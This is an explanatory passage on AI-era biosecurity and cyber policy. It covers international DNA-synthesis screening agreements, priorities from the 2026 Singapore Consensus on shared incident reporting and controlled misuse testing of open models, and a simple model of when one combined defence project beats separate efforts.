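Agreements on DNA screening combine coordination with biodefence. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes current screening as uneven and recommends a standardised system that uses AI. One country's rules help on their own, but a determined buyer can order from a company abroad that doesn't screen. Countries therefore gain from agreeing on a common standard and checking compliance, perhaps by sending test orders. Inspecting a few hundred companies would be much easier than inspecting a rival's data centres, and a successful screening agreement might give governments some practice for harder ones.

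*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI safety researchers, lists shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities. Defenders would learn from the reports what to fix, and forecasters would have outcomes to learn from. The statement also lists retraining openly released models for harm, under controlled conditions, to see what attackers could do with them. That would help to estimate when the early threat will arrive, which would improve the estimates in the model as well as the defences.

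A project with two aims can serve both badly. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI scenarios rather than a single strategy that tries to handle both well. In the model, when the best defence and the best general tool are equally valuable, a combined project beats either only if the shares of their effects that it achieves add up to more than 100%. A project that achieves 60% of each would pass this test, and one that achieves 60% of the defence's effect and 30% of the tool's would fail. An agreement on DNA screening probably achieves most of what a good biological defence would, so it needs to add only a little practice in verification to pass. A general crisis assistant with a section on cyberattacks might achieve a small part of each, and a team would probably do better to build one or the other.
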